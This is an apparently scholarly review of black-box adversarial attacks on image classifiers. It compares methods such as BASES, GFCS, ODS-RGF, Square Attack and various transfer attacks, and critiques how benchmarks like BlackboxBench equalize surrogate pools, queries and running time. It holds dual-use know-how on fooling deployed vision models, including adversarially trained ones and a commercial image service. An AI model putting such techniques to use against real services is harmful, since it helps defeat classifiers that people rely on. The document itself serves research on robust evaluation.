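In another test, on Tiny ImageNet, Cai and colleagues used the 16 local networks from Simulator Attack as the surrogate pool for BASES. Its untargeted attacks succeeded on every image with an average of 1.0 queries, so the first query was almost always enough and feedback hardly mattered. Simulator Attack had needed 811 to 1,445 queries per success on the same targets, although a transfer attack using its local networks' gradients would have succeeded on the first query in nearly every case.

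### Local work before each query

With 20 surrogates and ten steps, BASES computes 200 gradients per query. GFCS computes one gradient for every one or two queries. A successful targeted attack on VGG-19 therefore took BASES roughly 600 gradient computations and GFCS at most about 100.

Cai and colleagues report that preparing one query took 2.4 seconds with four surrogates, 9.6 with ten and 18 with twenty, on a single graphics card from 2018. With twenty surrogates and three queries per image, each image takes 54 seconds. They consider this small because the attack needs so few queries, which is reasonable for a handful of images, but a thousand images would take about 15 hours.

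In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) more carefully measured the resources each added model uses. They made 1,000 adversarial images with a simple ten-step transfer attack, varying the number of surrogates used in each step.

| Surrogates per step | Time for 1,000 images | Peak graphics memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 minutes | 11.2 GB |
| 3 | 4.5 minutes | 13.3 GB |
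| 4 | 5.4 minutes | 18.4 GB |

Each additional model added roughly a minute here, and about 28 minutes in a more elaborate transfer attack that samples many nearby images. Running time also depends on architecture. Four ResNets took 1.8 minutes, while four models from a larger family took 6.4. By these measurements, four surrogates and ten steps take about a third of a second per image, far less than the 2.4 seconds in the BASES experiments. Newer hardware and batch processing probably explain most of the difference, so the BASES times are not a lower limit.

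Yang, Zhang and colleagues also developed a transfer attack that picks four surrogates at random from a pool of 20 at each step. Averaged over eight targets, it succeeded on 88.4% of images. Using the same four surrogates throughout gave 72.6%, and using all 20 at every step gave 93.2% but required five times as many gradient computations. Random selection achieved about three quarters of the gain from the larger pool without computing more gradients than the fixed set of four. A comparison should therefore report how many surrogates the attacker has separately from how many gradients the attack computes.

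### The size of the pool as an assumption

*TransferBench* (Brau, Pintor and colleagues) lists the surrogate pools used in eight attacks. Six attacks used three or four surrogates, including the Subspace Attack with three and GFCS with four. Another used ten, and BASES used 20. These counts are for the main settings. The Subspace Attack used five on CIFAR-10, and GFCS was also run with one.

Unequal surrogate pools can produce large differences between attacks even if the search methods are identical. For example, a crude attack could make one adversarial image on each surrogate and send them to the target in turn. If each had a 20% chance of working, independently of the others, the attack would succeed on 49% of source images with three surrogates, 59% with four and 99% with 20. Real surrogates tend to fail on the same images, so the gain would be smaller, but in a results table it would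 still look like an advantage of the algorithm.

A larger pool is also more likely to contain a model similar to the target, and the BASES ablation cannot separate this effect from that of size. Cai and colleagues attacked 100 images with pools of 4, 10 and 20 models, and the success rate rose with each increase. On DenseNet-121, it reached 98% with 10 surrogates and 100% with 20. But the pool of 4 had no DenseNet, while the pool of 10 added DenseNet-161 and the pool of 20 added DenseNet-201 as well. Similarly, when the target was ResNeXt-50, the pool of 10 added ResNeXt-101. Testing size alone would have required excluding models from the target's family from every pool.

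The kind of surrogate can greatly affect the success rate even when the number of surrogates stays the same. Yang, Zhang and colleagues added a fourth model to three convolutional networks and attacked DeiT-B, a transformer-based classifier. The success rate was 63.7% when the fourth model was ResNet-50, another convolutional network, 84.4% when it was the transformer ViT-B, and 93.8% when it was CaiT-S, also a transformer. Against a small convolutional target, the choice of fourth model changed the success rate by less than half a percentage point.

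BASES had a similar weakness. In a label-only test, Cai and colleagues prepared up to 50 queries by attacking VGG-19 locally, then tried them on six other classifiers. The queries fooled five of these on nearly every image, but fooled the transformer ViT-L-16 on only 63% of images. The pool of 20 surrogates included only one transformer.

Running every attack with the same pool of surrogates, as *TransferBench* later did, removes differences in how many surrogates each one uses. The choice of pool still matters, because a pool made up mostly of models similar to the target favors attacks that follow surrogate gradients closely.

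### BASES against adversarially trained models

Surrogates can also differ from the target in how they were trained. Adversarial training teaches a classifier to label adversarial images correctly, which changes the weaknesses an attacker can exploit. Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024), in *RobustBlack*, tested BASES against such models, using the first ten surrogates of the original pool. They ran untargeted attacks on 5,000 ImageNet images under an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, a quarter of the original limit. They then repeated some tests with adversarially trained surrogates, a WideResNet-101-2 and a Swin-B.

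| Target | BASES, standard surrogates | BASES, adversarially trained surrogates | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-50 | 81.08% | 17.94% | – | – |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 2.83% | – | 16.05% | 43.84% |
| Adversarially trained Swin-L | 1.26% | 12.55% | 8.65% | 25.98% |

AutoAttack, a standard test with full access to the target, fooled the adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 43.84% of images, so many of the images on which BASES failed could be changed successfully within the limit. Square Attack found more successful changes than BASES without any surrogate, but it could use up to 1,000 queries per image, while BASES stopped after 20 weight updates, or about 41 queries.

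More resources hardly helped BASES against the adversarially trained ResNet-50. Its success rate stayed at 2.56% with four times as many optimization steps. With the perturbation limit raised to 16/255, it succeeded on 13.76% of images, compared with 99.56% for the standard ResNet-50. Doubling the query budget at that limit raised the rate only to 14.05%. The surrogates seem to have been the main obstacle. Djilani and colleagues found that the gradients of adversarially trained targets align better with those of adversarially trained surrogates, even when the architectures are very different.

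The tenfold improvement on Swin-L came with an unusually suitable surrogate. Swin-B is a smaller model from the same family, and the same group trained it with similar methods. Against the standard ResNet-50, the new surrogates lowered success by 63 points. An attacker choosing a surrogate pool therefore benefits from knowing the target's likely architecture and whether it is adversarially trained. BASES also did better against a defence that combines an adversarially trained model with a standard one than against the older adversarially trained ResNets, although the combination is much stronger under AutoAttack. Djilani and colleagues suspect that this is because the standard model in the combination resembles the surrogates.

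Lord and colleagues had reported better results for the attacker. With four standard surrogates, GFCS remained the most efficient of the attacks they tested against an adversarially trained Inception-v3. But that model's creators had trained it only against single-step attacks, and had already found that multi-step attacks could defeat it.

Djilani and colleagues estimate that BASES makes about 2,000 local model calls per image, based on 20 rounds of ten steps on ten surrogates. The published algorithm makes two images in each round, which would roughly double that number when an attack uses the whole budget.

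### Whether to charge for surrogates

Using more surrogates to reduce queries is a reasonable choice. Cai and colleagues argue that many real services do not let ordinary users make many queries, and that image classifiers are plentiful enough that needing a large pool is not a serious obstacle. Yang, Zhang and colleagues go further and call it "meaningless" to restrict the number of surrogates when so many are available online. A provider could also notice queries, but not computation that the attacker runs locally.

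On VGG-19, BASES needed 98 fewer queries per image than GFCS. At the $1.50 per thousand queries that Li and colleagues paid Google, this saves about 15 cents per image in exchange for up to 54 seconds of computation. BASES would therefore be cheaper as long as the graphics card cost less than about $10 an hour.

This argument works best for ImageNet. Cai and colleagues could draw on dozens of Torchvision models that had the target's thousand classes and were trained on the same photographs, so their pool was diverse in architecture but not in data. They acknowledge that finding a diverse pool could be harder for other tasks. Lord and colleagues take no position on whether an attacker would realistically have both surrogates and the target's scores. They are more interested in what easy transfer implies about how similar the networks are. An attacker who had to train substitute models for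 a private classifier would need set-up queries, which the provider could see.

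## The re-test that gave baselines the same surrogates and the same time

ODS-RGF, a prior-guided attack, had been reported to need fewer queries than Square Attack. When Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four surrogates as ODS-RGF, the ranking reversed. Another ranking reversed when they compared transfer attacks after equal running time instead of an equal number of steps.

### ODS-RGF and its surrogate-free rival

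*Diversity can be Transferred*, by Tashiro, Song and Ermon, introduced ODS-RGF in 2020. ODS-RGF replaces RGF's random directions with output-diversified ones, which come from randomly weighting a surrogate's class scores. GFCS later used these output-diversified directions as its fallback.

Tashiro and colleagues reasoned that random pixel changes barely move a classifier's scores, so queries that use them provide little information. They tested this with VGG-19 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. Changes made with the surrogate spread the target's outputs about ten times as widely as random changes of the same size. A surrogate with random weights gave no such benefit.

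They then compared ODS-RGF with Square Attack on 300 ImageNet images that the target, a ResNet-50, classified correctly. ODS-RGF used four surrogates: VGG-19, ResNet-34, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV2. Square Attack used none, which they disclosed in their results table. The query cap was 20,000 for untargeted attacks and 60,000 for targeted ones. The table below gives average queries, with success rates in brackets.

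| Limit and goal | Square Attack | ODS-RGF |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, untargeted | 647 (99.7%) | 144 (100%) |
| ℓ2, targeted | 11,647 (96.7%) | 1,285 (99.0%) |
| ℓ∞, untargeted | 60 (100%) | 78 (100%) |
| ℓ∞, targeted | 2,317 (100%) | 1,242 (97.7%) |

ODS-RGF outperformed the other attacks by a large margin under the ℓ2 limit. Under the ℓ∞ limit, Square Attack needed fewer queries than ODS-RGF in untargeted attacks, even without surrogates, and Tashiro and colleagues called the two comparable.

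In the last row, which Suya and colleagues chose for their re-test, the original ranking depends on how one counts failures, even before Square Attack gets a surrogate. A success rate of 97.7% means that ODS-RGF failed on seven of the 300 images. Counted at the cap of 60,000 queries, those seven would add 1,400 to the average, more than the reported average of 1,242. The published average must therefore leave failures out or count them at less than the cap. If it covers only successes, counting failures at the cap raises it to about 2,610, which is worse than Square Attack's 2,317.

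Tashiro and colleagues also compared ODS-RGF with P-RGF, giving both the same ResNet-34 surrogate and a cap of 10,000 queries. In targeted attacks under the ℓ∞ limit, ODS-RGF succeeded on 92.0% of images and P-RGF on 65.3%. In untargeted attacks under the ℓ2 limit, both succeeded on every image, but ODS-RGF averaged 133 queries and P-RGF 211. This is much better evidence for the new directions than the comparison with Square Attack, because both attacks had the same surrogate.

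### Trying transfer first

An attacker with surrogates can try a transfer attack first and use queries only where it fails. *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019) combined the two kinds of attack before ODS-RGF appeared. It considered three ways local models might help: an image that failed to transfer might be a better starting point for the query attack than the original image, the target's outputs might be useful for retraining the local models, and the local models' gradients might guide the search directly.

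Only the first idea was generally useful. On normally trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, the combined attack needed over 75% fewer queries on average than the query attacks alone. On ImageNet, targeted transfer attacks succeeded on 3.4% of images, but continuing with queries brought the success rate close to 100%.

Suya, Chi and colleagues set the third idea aside because the gradients of local and target models were almost at right angles in their own tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where images are small. This objection is weaker for ImageNet because, by Cheng and colleagues' formula, a surrogate gradient can be worth following there at a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. P-RGF's results support the formula.

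They also considered an attacker who wants a certain number of adversarial images and doesn't mind which photographs they come from. When the attacker needed ten from a pool of 100 ImageNet photographs, attacking the most promising photographs first took over 70% fewer queries than attacking them in random order. An average over all 100 photographs would not show this saving.

### Hybrid-Square

For their re-test, Suya and colleagues built Hybrid-Square, which uses the surrogates to make a candidate image for each photograph and sends it to the target. It then runs Square Attack only on the photographs whose candidates failed. They compared Hybrid-Square with the published attacks in the targeted ℓ∞ setting.

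| Attack | Surrogates used | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | None | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Four | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Hybrid-Square | Four | 100% | 117 |

With surrogates, the older attack needed less than a tenth of ODS-RGF's queries and had no failures, so its lead does not depend on how one counts failures.

The first two rows repeat the figures of Tashiro and colleagues exactly, so Suya and colleagues probably copied them and ran only Hybrid-Square. They say they followed the original set-up, which implies the same 300-image design, ResNet-50 target and cap of 60,000 queries. But they do not list the four surrogates for this test, and the pool their appendix gives for all their attacks includes ResNet-50. If they had used that pool against the original target, the attacker would have had the target itself as a surrogate. They presumably used the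 original four, since they also say their surrogates and targets never overlap, but the published description leaves some doubt.

The averages also suggest that the transfer step alone succeeded on most images. If testing a candidate takes one query and Square Attack then needs its usual 2,317 queries on each remaining image, an overall average of 117 would mean that only about 5% of images, or 15 out of 300, were left for Square Attack. The share left could be larger if Square Attack started from the failed candidates and so needed fewer queries.

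A transfer rate near 95% would be far above the 3.4% in *Hybrid Batch Attacks*. Transfer methods had improved since then, and Suya, Chi and colleagues had left some newer ones out of their experiments. The two tests also used different surrogates and targets. Suya and colleagues don't name the transfer method for Hybrid-Square, so one can't tell whether an equally strong version was available in 2020.

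The re-test shows that, at least in this setting, the original comparison gave an attacker with four surrogates no good reason to prefer ODS-RGF, because a much simpler use of the same surrogates worked better. It does not show that Square Attack searches better than ODS-RGF, because only Square Attack had a transfer step. If ODS-RGF had also attacked only the 5% of images left after that step, at its usual 1,242 queries each, its average over all images would have been about 63 queries. Hybrid-Square's lead might then have disappeared, although ODS-RGF could still have failed on a few images.

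Tashiro and colleagues had already tried starting ODS-RGF from transfer images in an appendix. It performed comparably to TREMBA, which searches among a generator's outputs, when both attacks used the same surrogates. A similar version of ODS-RGF would have been a fairer rival for Hybrid-Square. Suya and colleagues re-tested only one of the four comparisons with Square Attack, and they call that experiment preliminary. None of these papers tested Square Attack with the surrogates under the ℓ2 limit, where ODS-RGF had its largest leads.

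### More information and worse results

One way to match assumptions is to give a baseline extra resources. An attack that needs less information than the new one is also a useful baseline, because an attacker can always ignore the extra information. Suya and colleagues demonstrated this with top-k feedback, where the target returns scores only for its k most likely classes.

Top-k feedback causes little trouble for an untargeted attack. The correct class stays at the top of the list until the attack succeeds, so its score is always visible. In a targeted attack, the target class may be missing from the list, and the attacker then can't tell whether a small change to the photograph makes that class more likely.

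The existing solution, a version of the gradient-estimating attack NES, works like a label-only attack. It starts from a picture of the wanted class and moves it towards the photograph while keeping that class on the list. Suya and colleagues adapted Square Attack to work the same way. NES uses a fixed threshold on the loss to decide when to move closer, but a fixed threshold did not work with Square Attack's random squares. They instead started with a threshold of 1 and halved it whenever ten steps in a row produced no useful image closer to the photograph.

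They tested both attacks with a cap of 100,000 queries and the most restricted top-k feedback, which is the score of only the most likely class. The adapted Square Attack did significantly better than NES as the number of queries grew, and its success rate reached just over 30%. A paper that compared only attacks designed for top-k scores could have reported a new record without testing against the adapted Square Attack.

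But SignFlip, which also keeps the target class on top but uses only labels, did better than the adapted Square Attack at most query counts. Any comparison of score-based attacks should therefore include a label-only attack, since a new method that loses to it has not made good use of the scores. Square Attack likewise belonged in the original ODS-RGF comparison as a minimum to beat. The mistake was to treat beating it as evidence that ODS-RGF was the best way to use four surrogates.

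The room for improvement is hard to estimate. At 10,000 queries, Suya and colleagues put the success rate at 20% for the best label-only attack and close to 100% for attacks that see every score. A good top-k attack should fall between them, depending on how much the missing scores matter. Suya and colleagues suggest the same approach for auxiliary data. Researchers should compare a method designed for an attacker with plenty of data against methods designed for small amounts, and show how each method's results change as the amount grows.

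### From equal iterations to equal time

Transfer attacks raise a different fairness problem because they need no feedback from the target while they run. Researchers usually give each attack the same number of iterations, each of which updates the image once. Most use 10 for untargeted attacks, and one of the few papers with targeted attacks used 40. But the same number of iterations can require several times as much computation in one attack as in another.

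Suya and colleagues collected 20 transfer attacks, all variants of a method that takes small steps along the sign of the surrogate's gradient. For their plots, they selected 11 with a wide range of running times. Every attack used the same four surrogates, DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16, on 100 ImageNet images. The main ℓ∞ limit was 16/255, and the target models differed from the surrogates.

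The re-test first ran targeted attacks for 100 iterations instead of 40, and most of them improved. It then gave every attack 30 minutes per batch of five images. Both tests recorded the success rate throughout the run, so readers could compare attacks at any point.

On DenseNet-201, the ranking of two attacks depended on whether they were compared after the same number of iterations or the same amount of time. MIDI-FGSM combines momentum, which carries over part of the previous gradients, with random resizing of the image. SMI-FGSM steadies its gradient by using information from different regions of the image. SMI-FGSM was slightly ahead after 100 iterations, but MIDI-FGSM ran nearly twice as fast and was ahead when both had the same time. When it ran for long enough, MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%, and it reached that level before a third attack, Admix-FGSM,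 had finished 40 iterations.

Time is closer to what limits an attacker, but the amount of time still matters. Thirty minutes for five images is six minutes each, or 100 hours for a thousand images. An attacker with a deadline might have only a few seconds per image. For that attacker, the left-hand end of the curve is more relevant, and the ranking may differ there.

Running an attack for longer does not always help. MIDI-FGSM's success rate later fluctuated between 70% and 80%. Against an adversarially trained Inception-v3, another attack, SMIMI-FGSM, was most successful after about ten iterations, although its loss on the surrogates kept rising until the end. The attacker also cannot use the success rate against the surrogates to decide when to stop, because that rate reached 100% almost immediately, long before success against the target peaked.

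Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until their success rates level off. A researcher can check the success rate on the target after every iteration, but a true transfer attacker cannot. Reporting the highest rate observed would make the attack look stronger than it would be in practice. A fairer test would choose the stopping time on a separate model, then apply it unchanged to the target.

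It would be easier for an attacker who can query the target to send it the current image every ten iterations and stop at the first success. Over 100 iterations this would take at most ten queries, and it would catch images that fool the target halfway through but not at the end. A transfer attack used this way is already a simple prior-guided attack, and would make a sensible baseline for more elaborate ones.

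The choice of target also affected the ranking. Many untargeted attacks succeed on nearly every image against standard models, so their success rates differ little. The gap between the best and worst attacks was about 30 percentage points against an adversarially trained model. SMIMI-FGSM did well in most settings, but two other attacks beat it on a target trained to resist attacks from several models.

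### Local running time for query attacks

In an appendix, Suya and colleagues made a similar comparison for attacks that query the target. They chose BayesOpt and RayS, two label-only attacks that place very different demands on the attacker's computer. BayesOpt chooses each query using a statistical model fitted to all the answers so far. The model uses a table that grows with the square of the number of queries, so it becomes slow and takes up a lot of memory. RayS is a search method that needs very little computation.

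The re-test used untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with the query caps from the original papers, 1,000 for BayesOpt and 10,000 for RayS. BayesOpt fooled the target on more images than RayS at the same low number of queries, but RayS was well ahead after the same amount of local running time.

The trade-off disappeared when the target returned all its scores. Square Attack beat the score-based version of BayesOpt on both measures, even though BayesOpt was designed for small query budgets. About 35% of the images needed just one query from Square Attack, because its random starting pattern already fooled the target. These easy images make any attack look fast, so a harder targeted test would have been more informative. Suya and colleagues tried one with the label-only BayesOpt, but it did not succeed within its cap.

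Local running time also leaves out the time spent waiting for the target. Suppose attack A needs 200 queries and two seconds of local work before each, while attack B needs 1,000 queries and almost no local work. If the target answers in 0.2 seconds, A takes 440 seconds and B about 200. If a service accepts only one query every ten seconds, A can do its local work while it waits and finishes in about 2,000 seconds, compared with 10,000 for B. A comparison should therefore report queries and local time separately, so that readers can account for the delays of their own target.

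### Does running time measure the attack or the computer?

One objection to equal time is that running time depends on the hardware and the code. Suya and colleagues used a single GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card with 11 GB of memory. On a faster card, every attack would complete more iterations in 30 minutes, so another laboratory would need similar equipment to reproduce the figures. Counting iterations avoids this problem, since 40 iterations are the same on any computer.

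They reply that more abstract measures have a similar weakness, because the running times of an attack's components are hard to standardize across hardware. They accept that both approaches have merits and limitations. They also ran only one experiment at a time on the machine, so that other jobs could not slow some attacks.

This reply is fairly convincing for attacks that do the same kind of work. If two attacks spend almost all their time computing gradients on the same surrogates, a faster card should speed up both by a similar factor. MIDI-FGSM would then probably still be twice as fast as SMI-FGSM on different hardware, although the time at which it takes the lead would change.

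A timed comparison is less convincing when attacks use hardware differently. To fit every attack into the GPU's memory, Suya and colleagues processed only five images at once. An attack that needs little memory could have processed more images per hour in larger batches, so the test may have understated its speed. The quality of the code can matter even more. They left out one attack based on Bayesian optimization because its published code was extremely slow, did much of its computation on the CPU, and did not produce successful attacks. Timing that code would have been a poor test of the idea behind the attack.

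Counting gradient computations would remove part of the disagreement. This count, unlike the number of iterations, rises when an attack averages gradients over several copies of an image or several surrogates. It also does not depend on the graphics card, as running time does. However, it leaves out other work, such as BayesOpt's statistical model, and counts a gradient from a large network the same as one from a small network. Researchers could report gradient counts for each model alongside running time and hardware, so readers could see why one attack was faster.

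### An early transfer attack that beat its successors

A new technique can also look better than an old one because it uses more computation per iteration, even when both run for the same number of iterations. In *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested 23 transfer attacks, grouped by the main technique each used. They judged that only about half of the transferability comparisons in earlier work were fair. None of the papers that introduced these attacks included a statistical analysis of its results.

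Their clearest example concerns attacks that alter the image before computing each gradient, so that the result depends less on one surrogate's peculiarities. The earliest, DI, randomly resizes and pads the image. Several later attacks averaged gradients over many altered copies, but the papers introducing them gave DI only one copy. Zhao and colleagues repeated one such comparison with Inception-v3 as the surrogate and ResNet-50 as the target. The later attack, VT, succeeded on 68.62% of images with 20 copies, and DI on 65.38% with one. When DI also got 20 copies, its success rate rose to 76.46%.

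In the main test, every attack in this group used five copies, 50 iterations, a ResNet-50 surrogate and an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255. The table gives untargeted success rates over 5,000 ImageNet images.

| Attack | Change to the image | DenseNet-121 | VGG-19 | Inception-v3 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI (2019) | Resizing and padding | 99.0% | 99.1% | 69.8% | 36.9% |
| TI (2019) | Shifting | 96.9% | 96.1% | 63.0% | 34.5% |
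| SI (2020) | Scaling pixel values | 93.8% | 85.6% | 61.8% | 29.5% |
| VT (2021) | Adding random noise | 95.4% | 92.5% | 67.1% | 35.9% |
| Admix (2021) | Mixing in another image | 86.7% | 83.5% | 53.4% | 26.5% |

DI came first on all four targets and Admix last. DI's lead over VT on the transformer ViT-B/16 was only one percentage point, which may be chance, since the standard deviation for attacks with a random element was up to 1.3 points when Zhao and colleagues repeated their experiments on smaller sets of 1,000 images. The gap between DI and Admix is far too large to be chance, and Admix also looked weak in the timed comparison by Suya and colleagues.

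Giving each attack the same number of copies is close to giving it the same number of gradient computations, so the result also addresses much of the concern about unequal work within this group. Zhao and colleagues also tested each attack's main technique alone, which could have favored DI because some of the later attacks normally include other techniques. When they added a well-known attack from another group to each one, the order within the group stayed largely the same.

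Their results also complicate the advice to run attacks for longer. Untargeted momentum attacks worked best within 10 iterations and sometimes got worse afterwards, while other kinds of attack needed more. Zhao and colleagues therefore used 10 iterations for the momentum attacks and 50 for the other iterative ones. This compares each attack near its best, whereas a fixed time limit compares what each can do with the same resources. They recommend plotting success against iterations, which lets readers make either comparison if the paper also reports the time per iteration.

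The ranking also depended on the target's defences, and DI was not the best of its group against all of them. DI fooled Google's image-recognition service on 65 of 100 images, and Admix fooled it on 67. That difference is too small to rank the two, but it does not show that DI is better there.

DI's success was also limited to its own group. The strongest attacks overall used a generator trained in advance to produce image changes. One, GAPF, succeeded on 99.2% of images against Inception-v3, compared with DI's 69.8%. Its generator required additional training images and computation, while DI used a ready-made surrogate. The generator attacks also tended to make the most visible changes, although every attack had the same ℓ∞ limit. Ten graduate students who compared 3,000 pairs of images rated the generator attacks' images worst for visual quality.

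## BlackboxBench: ranking 29 query attacks in one codebase

Ranking many attacks at once used to require comparing figures from different papers. Surveys such as *Back in Black* sorted attacks by what the attacker knows, but largely relied on the original papers for results. Those results can differ even for the same attack, as they did for Bandits in two papers.

BlackboxBench reruns the attacks under common settings. Zheng and colleagues, who built it, complain that researchers test new attacks on different models and datasets and compare them with only a few earlier methods, which makes it hard to tell how much progress the field has made. Existing software libraries did not help much because they mainly covered early black-box attacks and attacks with full access to the target.

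### Common settings for every attack

An early release, described by SRIBD, a research institute in Shenzhen, had 15 query attacks. Seven of these used the target's scores, and none of those seven used a surrogate. The 2025 version has 30 transfer attacks and 29 query attacks, of which 16 are score-based and 13 are label-only. Five of the score-based attacks (the Subspace Attack, P-RGF, BASES, CG-Attack and MCG) and one label-only attack (CISA) use surrogates.

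Every query attack follows the same loop. The program picks a starting image, queries the target, uses the output to propose a change and checks whether to accept it. Each attack supplies its own code for these steps, and the rest of the process stays the same.

| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 1,000, one per class |
| ℓ∞ limit | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| ℓ2 limit | 1 | 3 |
| Query cap, untargeted | 10,000 | 10,000 |
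| Query cap, targeted | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Normally trained targets | 4 | 5 |
| Adversarially trained targets | 2 | 3 |

Zheng and colleagues raised the cap for targeted attacks because most of them would not have fooled the target model on even one image within 10,000 queries. For each image, the attacker has to reach the class in the middle of the target's ranking, which is neither the easiest nor the hardest goal. The ℓ2 limit of 3 on ImageNet is stricter than the limit of 5 in the original tests of Square Attack, and several times stricter than the limit Cheng and colleagues used for P-RGF.

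These rules remove many of the differences that spoil comparisons between papers. Zheng and colleagues also repeated the attacks on five random sets of 1,000 ImageNet photographs to check whether the choice of photographs mattered. Success rates and average query counts barely changed, and the ranking stayed the same. Results varied a great deal from one photograph to another, but 1,000 photographs were enough to average this out.

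Hyperparameters, the numerical settings of each attack, are harder to match. Zheng and colleagues took them from the original papers where they could, and otherwise looked for values that worked reasonably well. Their table covers 13 of the 16 score-based attacks, and 11 of those use the same attack-specific values for both datasets, both norms and both goals. For example, PPBA, from Li and colleagues' *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, searches 1,500 dimensions on both CIFAR-10, where an image has 3,072 values, and ImageNet, where it has about 150,000. Using the same values is consistent, but they can suit one dataset much better than another, and Lord and colleagues' tests showed how much a single setting can matter.

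### The ranking on ImageNet

Zheng and colleagues summarize their results for one target, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They rank MCG first among the score-based attacks, both untargeted and targeted, and call P-RGF "remarkably comparable". Among the surrogate-free attacks, they pick out Square Attack and SignHunter. The success rates of MCG, P-RGF, BASES and CG-Attack rise fastest as the number of queries grows. CISA ranks first among the label-only attacks, so a surrogate-assisted attack ranks first with both score and label feedback.

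Zheng and colleagues also describe a turning point in 2022. They say that earlier score-based attacks usually improved either their success rate or their query count, and that surrogate-assisted attacks then improved both. The date is misleading because P-RGF and the Subspace Attack, both of which use surrogates, appeared in 2019. Zheng and colleagues cite P-RGF through a 2022 journal article. The apparent difference between older and newer attacks is therefore partly a difference between attacks without and with surrogates.

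ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and the transformer ViT-B/16 were harder for most attacks to fool than ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Inception-v3 was about as resistant as the newer models to some attacks, including Bandits. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the newer models divide up the space of images more smoothly, leaving fewer nearby regions with a wrong label. Their evidence is a set of plots, each showing a plane through three photographs, so it is suggestive at best. Surrogate-assisted attacks may also have been less effective against ViT-B/16 because the surrogates resembled it less than they resembled ResNet-50.

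### Different winners on CIFAR-10

The CIFAR-10 results on BlackboxBench's public leaderboard fit the summary less well. The table below covers ResNet-50, the only target with results for all five surrogate-assisted attacks. Judging by the attacks included, the setting is untargeted under the ℓ∞ limit. The last column counts each failure as 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Surrogate | Average per success | Median | Success rate | Average with failures |
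|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | Yes | 38 | 1 | 100% | 38 |
| SignHunter | No | 152 | 68 | 100% | 152 |
| PPBA | No | 65 | 16 | 99.1% | 154 |
| CG-Attack | Yes | 178 | 1 | 100% | 178 |
| Square Attack | No | 79 | 26 | 98.6% | 217 |
| P-RGF | Yes | 244 | 1 | 100% | 244 |
| BASES | Yes | 299 | 38 | 100% | 299 |
| Subspace Attack | Yes | 514 | 298 | 99.4% | 571 |

Of the five surrogate-assisted attacks, only MCG beat Square Attack on average queries per success. Counting failures puts CG-Attack ahead of Square Attack too, but still behind two other surrogate-free attacks. P-RGF, which Zheng and colleagues consider close to MCG on ImageNet, needed more than six times as many queries here. The surrogate-assisted attacks look better by median. At least half of CG-Attack's and P-RGF's successes took a single query, so their high averages must come from a minority of images that needed very many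 queries.

Under the ℓ2 limit, PPBA averaged the fewest queries per success on the same target, at 323. P-RGF averaged 412, BASES 479 and the Subspace Attack 760. The leaderboard has no ℓ2 results for MCG or CG-Attack.

CISA, the best label-only attack on ImageNet, also had mixed results. For untargeted attacks under the ℓ∞ limit, it averaged 1,033 queries on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-50, compared with 203 for SignFlip and 512 for RayS, neither of which uses a surrogate. All three attacks always succeeded. Under the ℓ2 limit, CISA performed best, averaging 256 queries compared with 487 for the next best attack.

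MCG beat Square Attack on every CIFAR-10 target, but the margin varied. The next table gives average queries per success, with success rates in brackets, again for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks.

| Target | Square Attack | CG-Attack | MCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79 (98.6%) | 178 (100%) | 38 (100%) |
| VGG-19 | 65 (100%) | 129 (99.9%) | 58 (100%) |
| DenseNet-121 | 72 (98.7%) | 170 (100%) | 48 (100%) |
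| Inception-v3 | 143 (98.1%) | 325 (99.7%) | 69 (100%) |
| Adversarially trained WRN-28-10, first version | 1,085 (53.4%) | 1,035 (58.4%) | 635 (95.6%) |
| Adversarially trained WRN-28-10, second version | 1,135 (50.1%) | 1,187 (56.1%) | 698 (94.8%) |

On VGG-19, a surrogate, a trained generator and everything MCG learned along the way saved seven queries per image.

The last two rows need caution. No other score-based attack fooled either model on more than 59% of images, although the label-only RayS reached 79% on both. Djilani and colleagues also found that surrogate guidance tends to fail against adversarially trained targets unless the surrogates had similar training. Zheng and colleagues give the two models' accuracy on unaltered images as 60.75% and 62.80%, which looks low because another adversarially trained WRN-28-10 in their transfer tests reaches 89.69%. These figures may instead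 be accuracies under attack. If so, the models still classified more than 60% of images correctly in earlier tests at almost the same limit, and a success rate of 95% for MCG, or even 53% for Square Attack, would be very hard to believe. In targeted attacks on the first of these models, MCG combined with Square Attack succeeded on only 17.4% of images.

### Which surrogates did each attack get?

The Subspace Attack, P-RGF and BASES are the only score-based attacks missing from the hyperparameter table. MCG has an entry, but its surrogate and trained-generator fields are blank. CG-Attack's entry describes the generator but doesn't name the model it learned to attack. The table therefore doesn't show that the five attacks had equal surrogates.

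Following the original papers would have given the attacks unequal surrogates. On ImageNet, P-RGF used one surrogate, the Subspace Attack used three and BASES used 20. Cai and colleagues' pool of 20 for BASES included ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and ViT-B/16, which are all targets in BlackboxBench. MCG's original ImageNet surrogate was a ResNet-50, the same architecture as the target in the main summary. If Zheng and colleagues kept these choices, some attacks had a near copy of the target, or perhaps the target itself, as a surrogate.

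The CIFAR-10 medians also suggest that the attacks were not equally well guided. The first query in BASES is a transfer attack from its whole surrogate pool, and on Tiny ImageNet that query almost always succeeded. On BlackboxBench's ResNet-50, BASES needed a median of 38 queries, while MCG, CG-Attack and P-RGF had medians of 1. If all four had used the same surrogates and an equally good transfer step, BASES should have fooled about as many images on its first query as the others did. Either its surrogates were worse or its settings suited them badly, and neither would be a flaw in the idea of searching over the surrogates' weights.

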